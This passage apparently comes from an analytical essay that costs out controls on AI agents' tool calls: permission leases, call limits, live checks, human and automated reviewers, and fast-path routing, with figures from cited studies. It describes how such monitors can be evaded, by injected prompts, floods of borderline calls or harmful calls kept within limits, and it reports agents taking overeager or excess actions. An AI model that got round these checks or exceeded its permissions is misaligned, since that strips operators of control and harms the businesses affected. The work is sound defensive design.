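Renewals cost c ÷ T an hour. A revocation can come at any point in a lease, so on average half the lease remains and the agents make a × T ÷ 2 unwanted calls. The total is:

cost per hour = c/T + r·a·h·T/2

The first term falls as the lease gets longer, and the second rises. The total is lowest where its slope, −c/T² + r·a·h/2, is zero:

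T = √(2c ÷ (r·a·h))

Suppose a renewal costs $0.0005, the shop revokes permission once every 1,000 hours (about six weeks), its agents make 400 changes an hour, and each unwanted change costs $2.50 to fix. Then r·a·h is 1 and T is √0.001, or 0.0316 hours (about 114 seconds). Renewals and expected harm each cost about 1.6 cents an hour, or about 3 cents in total. After a revocation, the agents would make about six unwanted changes on average and 13 at most.

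The shop doesn't need to hit 114 seconds exactly. A lease half or twice as long raises the total cost by only 25%.

*Lightweight Inter-transaction Caching with Precise Clocks and Dynamic Self-invalidation* (2020) calculates lease lengths for local copies of data. Its program estimates how often others read and change an item, tries several lease lengths and picks the one that should give the most up-to-date reads. It leaves out the harm from an outdated read, which in that system is a failed transaction. The shop has to include *h*, because a parcel may already have gone to the wrong address.

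### When to check every call instead

The shop could check every call with a central server. If each live check also costs $0.0005, the 400 checks each hour cost $0.20, about six times as much as the lease, but agents can do almost nothing once their access is revoked.

At its best length, a lease costs √(2c·r·a·h) an hour, which rises with the harm per call. Live checks cost c·a an hour, however harmful the calls are. The two are equal when:

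h = c·a ÷ (2r)

For the shop, this is $100. At that level of harm, the best lease lasts 18 seconds. The agents make only two calls in that time, so a lease saves little. This gives the shop a reason to draw a tier boundary at $100. Changes that would cost less than that to put right can run on a lease, and costlier ones should get a live check.

The boundary depends on what each option costs. One heartbeat can serve every agent, so renewals may be much cheaper than live checks. If a renewal costs a tenth as much as a live check, the boundary rises to $1,000.

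Like a lease, a live check doesn't judge the call itself, so the decision to involve a person needs a separate calculation.

### What the averages leave out

The shop may not know how often it will revoke permission. If it has run for 1,000 hours without a revocation, the true rate could still be about three per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence. The best lease would then be 66 seconds instead of 114, a fairly small change, but the boundary for live checks would fall from $100 to $33. A rough guess at the revocation rate is enough to set the lease length, which depends on the rate's square root, but the boundary needs a better estimate.

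The ordinary hourly call rate is also a poor predictor of the rate during an incident. At the four calls a second in Deochake's shutdown test, a 114-second lease would allow about 455 unwanted changes. If half of the shop's incidents ran at that speed, the average during incidents would be 7,400 calls an hour. The best lease would then fall to about 26 seconds and the boundary to about $5.

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, proposes a limit on calls instead of time, much like a chip card's limit on offline payments. Once the calls run out, the agent has to request a new credential, and the request fails if the operator has withdrawn permission. Parakhin simulated an agent that made 100 calls in each time step and lost its permission at the start:

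| Method | Unwanted calls |
|---|---|
| Lease of 60 steps | 6,000 |
| Check for revocation every 23 steps | 2,400 |
| Immediate notice, with a network delay of 5 steps | 500 |
| Limit of 50 calls | 50 |

The results match the formulas exactly because the simulation applies the same rules. In another scenario with much slower agents, a limit of 60 calls was no better than a lease, letting through 32 unwanted calls on average compared with 30.

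At the shop's normal speed, the best call limit is about 13 calls and costs $0.03 an hour, the same as the best lease. The shop should use both the call limit and the lease, because an agent with five unused calls could otherwise keep them for months.

Parakhin warns that an attacker could choose the most harmful calls within the limit. Thirteen average mistakes cost the shop about $32, but sending 13 laptops worth $1,500 each to a stranger would cost $19,500. An average can also obscure rare, very large losses. Average harm of $2.50 a call could mean that every mistake costs $2.50, or that one in 100,000 costs $250,000 and the rest cost nothing. The formula gives the same lease for both, although a small shop might not survive the second. The shop should therefore decide the largest loss it can bear from one call, require approval for any call that could exceed it, and use the formula only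 for the rest.

The model also assigns the same harm to every unwanted call, however many there are. But one prompt injection may affect all the agents at once. Staff who could correct 13 addresses before the parcels leave might not have time to correct 455, so the average harm per call would rise with the size of the incident.

The model also leaves out the time before the shop withdraws permission. The 600 wrong changes made before the stop in the earlier example would cost $1,500, while the 114-second lease adds about $16 on average. Noticing a problem one minute sooner would save about $17, slightly more than eliminating the lease's exposure.

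### The cost of an outage

If the server that renews leases goes down, an enforcement point that fails closed will soon refuse legitimate calls. Live checks stop the work at once, whereas an existing lease lets it continue for half the lease length on average. Suppose there are *q* outages an hour, each longer than a lease, and stopped work costs *s* an hour. The best length becomes:

T = √(2c ÷ (r·a·h − q·s))

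With one outage in 1,000 hours and stopped work at $200 an hour, the best lease grows only from 114 to 127 seconds. If stopped work costs $1,000 an hour or more, the formula has no solution, because a longer lease is always cheaper until it lasts as long as the outages. The operator would then do better to make the renewal server more reliable, since with a very long lease the operator would be unable to stop its agents.

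Deochake's heartbeats allow for lost messages differently. The enforcement point accepts each heartbeat for three extra intervals, so an agent can continue for an average of 3.5 intervals after a shutdown. At the shop's prices, the best interval would be 43 seconds, at a total cost of about $0.08 an hour. The recommended ten-second interval would cost $0.19 an hour, nearly as much as live checks. But a signature takes less than a millisecond, so a heartbeat probably costs far less than the $0.0005 assumed here. Ten seconds would be about right if a heartbeat cost a twentieth of that.

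### When human approval pays

Approval is worth having if it prevents more harm than it costs. Let *p* be the share of calls that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful calls that the reviewer catches, and *h* the harm from one of them. The costs are the reviewer's time *w*, the delay *D*, and wrongly refused calls. If the reviewer refuses a share *f* of harmless calls and each wrong refusal costs *g*, approval pays when:

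p·d·h > w + D + (1 − p)·f·g

Suppose a review takes two minutes of a manager's time at $30 an hour, or $1. The delay costs $0.50 in lost goodwill, the manager refuses 5% of harmless calls, and each wrong refusal costs $10. One review then costs about $2. The harm at which it pays for itself depends heavily on the two rates:

| Share of calls that are harmful | Share of those caught | Approval pays if the harm exceeds |
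|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | $285 |
| 1% | 17% | $1,170 |
| 1% | 5% | $3,990 |
| 0.1% | 70% | $2,860 |

Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command 17% of the time early in a session and 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. If a reviewer's attention declines that much, calls that were worth reviewing early in a session may not be worth reviewing later.

An extra request can also make the reviewer worse at judging all the others. Suppose the catch rate falls from *d* to *d′* when the shop adds more requests. If *E* is the expected harm in the existing requests, *e* the expected harm in the new ones and *k* the cost of reviewing the new ones, adding them pays only when:

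d′·e > k + (d − d′)·E

For example, a manager reviews 20 large refunds a day. One in 100 is wrong and each wrong one costs $5,000, so the expected harm is $1,000 a day. She catches 70% of the wrong ones, which prevents $700 of harm a day, and her reviews cost $40. The shop then sends her 80 small refunds a day as well, each worth $25 and equally likely to be wrong, and her catch rate falls to 40%. She prevents $8 of harm from small refunds, but $300 less from large ones, and the extra reviews cost $160. Adding the small refunds leaves the shop $452 a day worse off.

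The fall from 70% to 40% is invented, and the evidence for such a decline is mixed. In Yan's experiment, people who saw fewer prompts were no better at blocking excess actions. Even if the catch rate stayed at 70%, the extra reviews would cost $160 and prevent only $14 of harm.

People can also respond to frequent prompts by switching them off, which lowers the catch rate to zero. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which can run almost any program.

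### How long each check takes

Measured delays range from thousandths of a millisecond to more than half a minute. At the fast end, *aiAuthZ* reports the time its own program takes to apply fixed rules and record the decision. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) measures how the delay grows with the number of rules, and *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) times a rule service in the cloud. Two other papers time language models as reviewers. The model in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) allows a call, refuses it or asks the user a question, while the model in *PolicyGuard* (2026) checks changes against company policy and the conversation so far.

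| Check | Typical delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, without network time | 0.006–0.030 ms | *aiAuthZ* |
| 1,000 fixed rules, read one by one | 3.1 ms | *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* |
| 5,000 fixed rules, read one by one | 17 ms | *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* |
| Rule service in the cloud | 53 ms | Uchibeke |
| Model that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" | 0.15 seconds | *SAFETY SENTRY* |
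| Model that also gives a reason | 1.57 seconds | *SAFETY SENTRY* |
| Smaller model that checks company policy | 2.6 seconds | *PolicyGuard* |
| Larger model that checks company policy | 7.9 seconds | *PolicyGuard* |
| Person reading an approval screen | 16–39 seconds | Hossain and colleagues |

The tests used different computers and tasks, so only the large differences mean much. The figure for people also leaves out the wait before someone looks at the request, which might be half an hour if a manager is in a meeting.

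Averages can hide slow cases here too. With 5,000 rules, one check in 20 took 108 milliseconds or more. Delays also add up when calls run one after another. For an answer that needs ten calls, cloud rules add about half a second in total, a reviewer that takes 1.57 seconds per call adds about 16 seconds, and one that takes 7.9 seconds per call adds about 79 seconds.

A fast check can still be effective. Uchibeke, whose company develops the rule service, offered a $5,000 bounty to anyone who could talk an agent into a forbidden action. Attackers persuaded the model 74.6% of the time under loose rules, but none of 879 attempts succeeded under strict rules. The two groups of attackers were similar but not identical, and a harmful call that complies with the strict rules would still go undetected.

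Faster checks are less accurate when the decision needs judgement. In a test of 200 cases in *NEXUS* (2026), a small monitor took about 0.2 milliseconds and GPT-4o, an older model, took about 1.2 seconds. GPT-4o was more accurate, scoring 0.956 against 0.881 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. Poor engineering can also remove most of a small model's speed advantage. In *Parallax* (2026), a classifier that should take 10 to 50 milliseconds took 1.9 seconds, mostly because its software was slow to start. The full language model behind it took only 2.1 seconds.

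Automated reviewers are cheap as well as quick. In the tests of *PolicyGuard*, checking with GPT 5.4 added $2.25 over 200 simulated conversations, or about one cent each. In Anthropic's early tests, an automated reviewer missed 17% of harmful calls and wrongly refused 0.4% of harmless ones. At those rates and one cent per review, reviewing is worth the cost if a harmful call would do more than about $6 of damage, again assuming that 1% of calls are harmful and a wrong refusal costs $10. Wrong refusals make up four fifths of the cost, so the threshold would be lower if the agent could usually find another way to finish its task.

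The gap between this figure and the $285 for a manager is a strong argument for putting an automated reviewer first. Adding a person afterwards is then harder to justify, because fewer harmful calls remain. If the automated reviewer has caught 83% of them, a manager who catches 70% is worth the cost only when the harm exceeds about $1,660. That threshold is higher if she tends to miss the same calls as the software.

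### A fast path for known calls

A full check of every call could slow an agent considerably. Surapani and colleagues estimate that checking the task, the chain of delegation and the source of each argument may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. They propose a fast path with a light check for calls that the system has already verified as safe, and a slow path for new or riskier calls, with a full check and, if necessary, a person's confirmation.

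The benefit depends on how few calls need the slow path. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, which first compares a call and the origin of its arguments with earlier legitimate runs. If the result is unclear, it checks sensitive values, such as an email recipient, against a list of values from trusted sources. Both steps take less than 10 milliseconds. Only the remaining 3.1% of decisions go to a language model, which takes about 1.2 seconds, adding an average of less than 0.04 seconds per decision. On two public benchmarks, the system blocked 94.3% of successful prompt injections and allowed about 95% of harmless runs.

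OpenAI's coding agent also sends few calls to the slow path. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions within the company, of which 9,280 stayed inside a restricted environment and needed no review. An automated reviewer examined the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and asked the user in three. A person would have needed six hours to review all 720 actions at 30 seconds each. The automated reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions in tests with artificial cases, so it may have approved some actions that it should have refused.

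A fast path saves time only if the system can recognise a known call correctly. Surapani and colleagues consider this an unsolved problem. It is difficult partly because a safe call can later become unsafe. *Faramesh* (2026) stores the decision for an exact call and reuses it only while the rules and the relevant facts stay the same. Suppose the shop's system approves a small refund for order 1182 and stores that decision. If the agent requests the identical refund an hour later, a system that compares only the calls will pay twice. The system must also check whether the order already has a refund.

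A familiar call isn't always harmless either. Each of the 102 small refunds in the earlier example would look like thousands of legitimate ones, so the fast path needs the same limits on totals as any other route. At the shop, a call should count as known only if it uses a listed tool within fixed limits, and the enforcement point should check those limits on every call.

The router can also be too cautious. *Jev-Guard* (2026) reports a small test of a fast reviewer against a slower language model. The fast reviewer took an average of 1.33 seconds a task and the slower one took 4.80 seconds, but agents completed only 51 of 64 ordinary tasks with the fast reviewer, compared with 57 with the slower one. The test can't show which was safer, because the agents committed no violations even without a reviewer.

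If an attacker floods the slow path with borderline calls, the overflow should wait, as it does for human reviewers. Sending it down the fast path instead would let an attacker get a harmful call past the full check by filling the queue.
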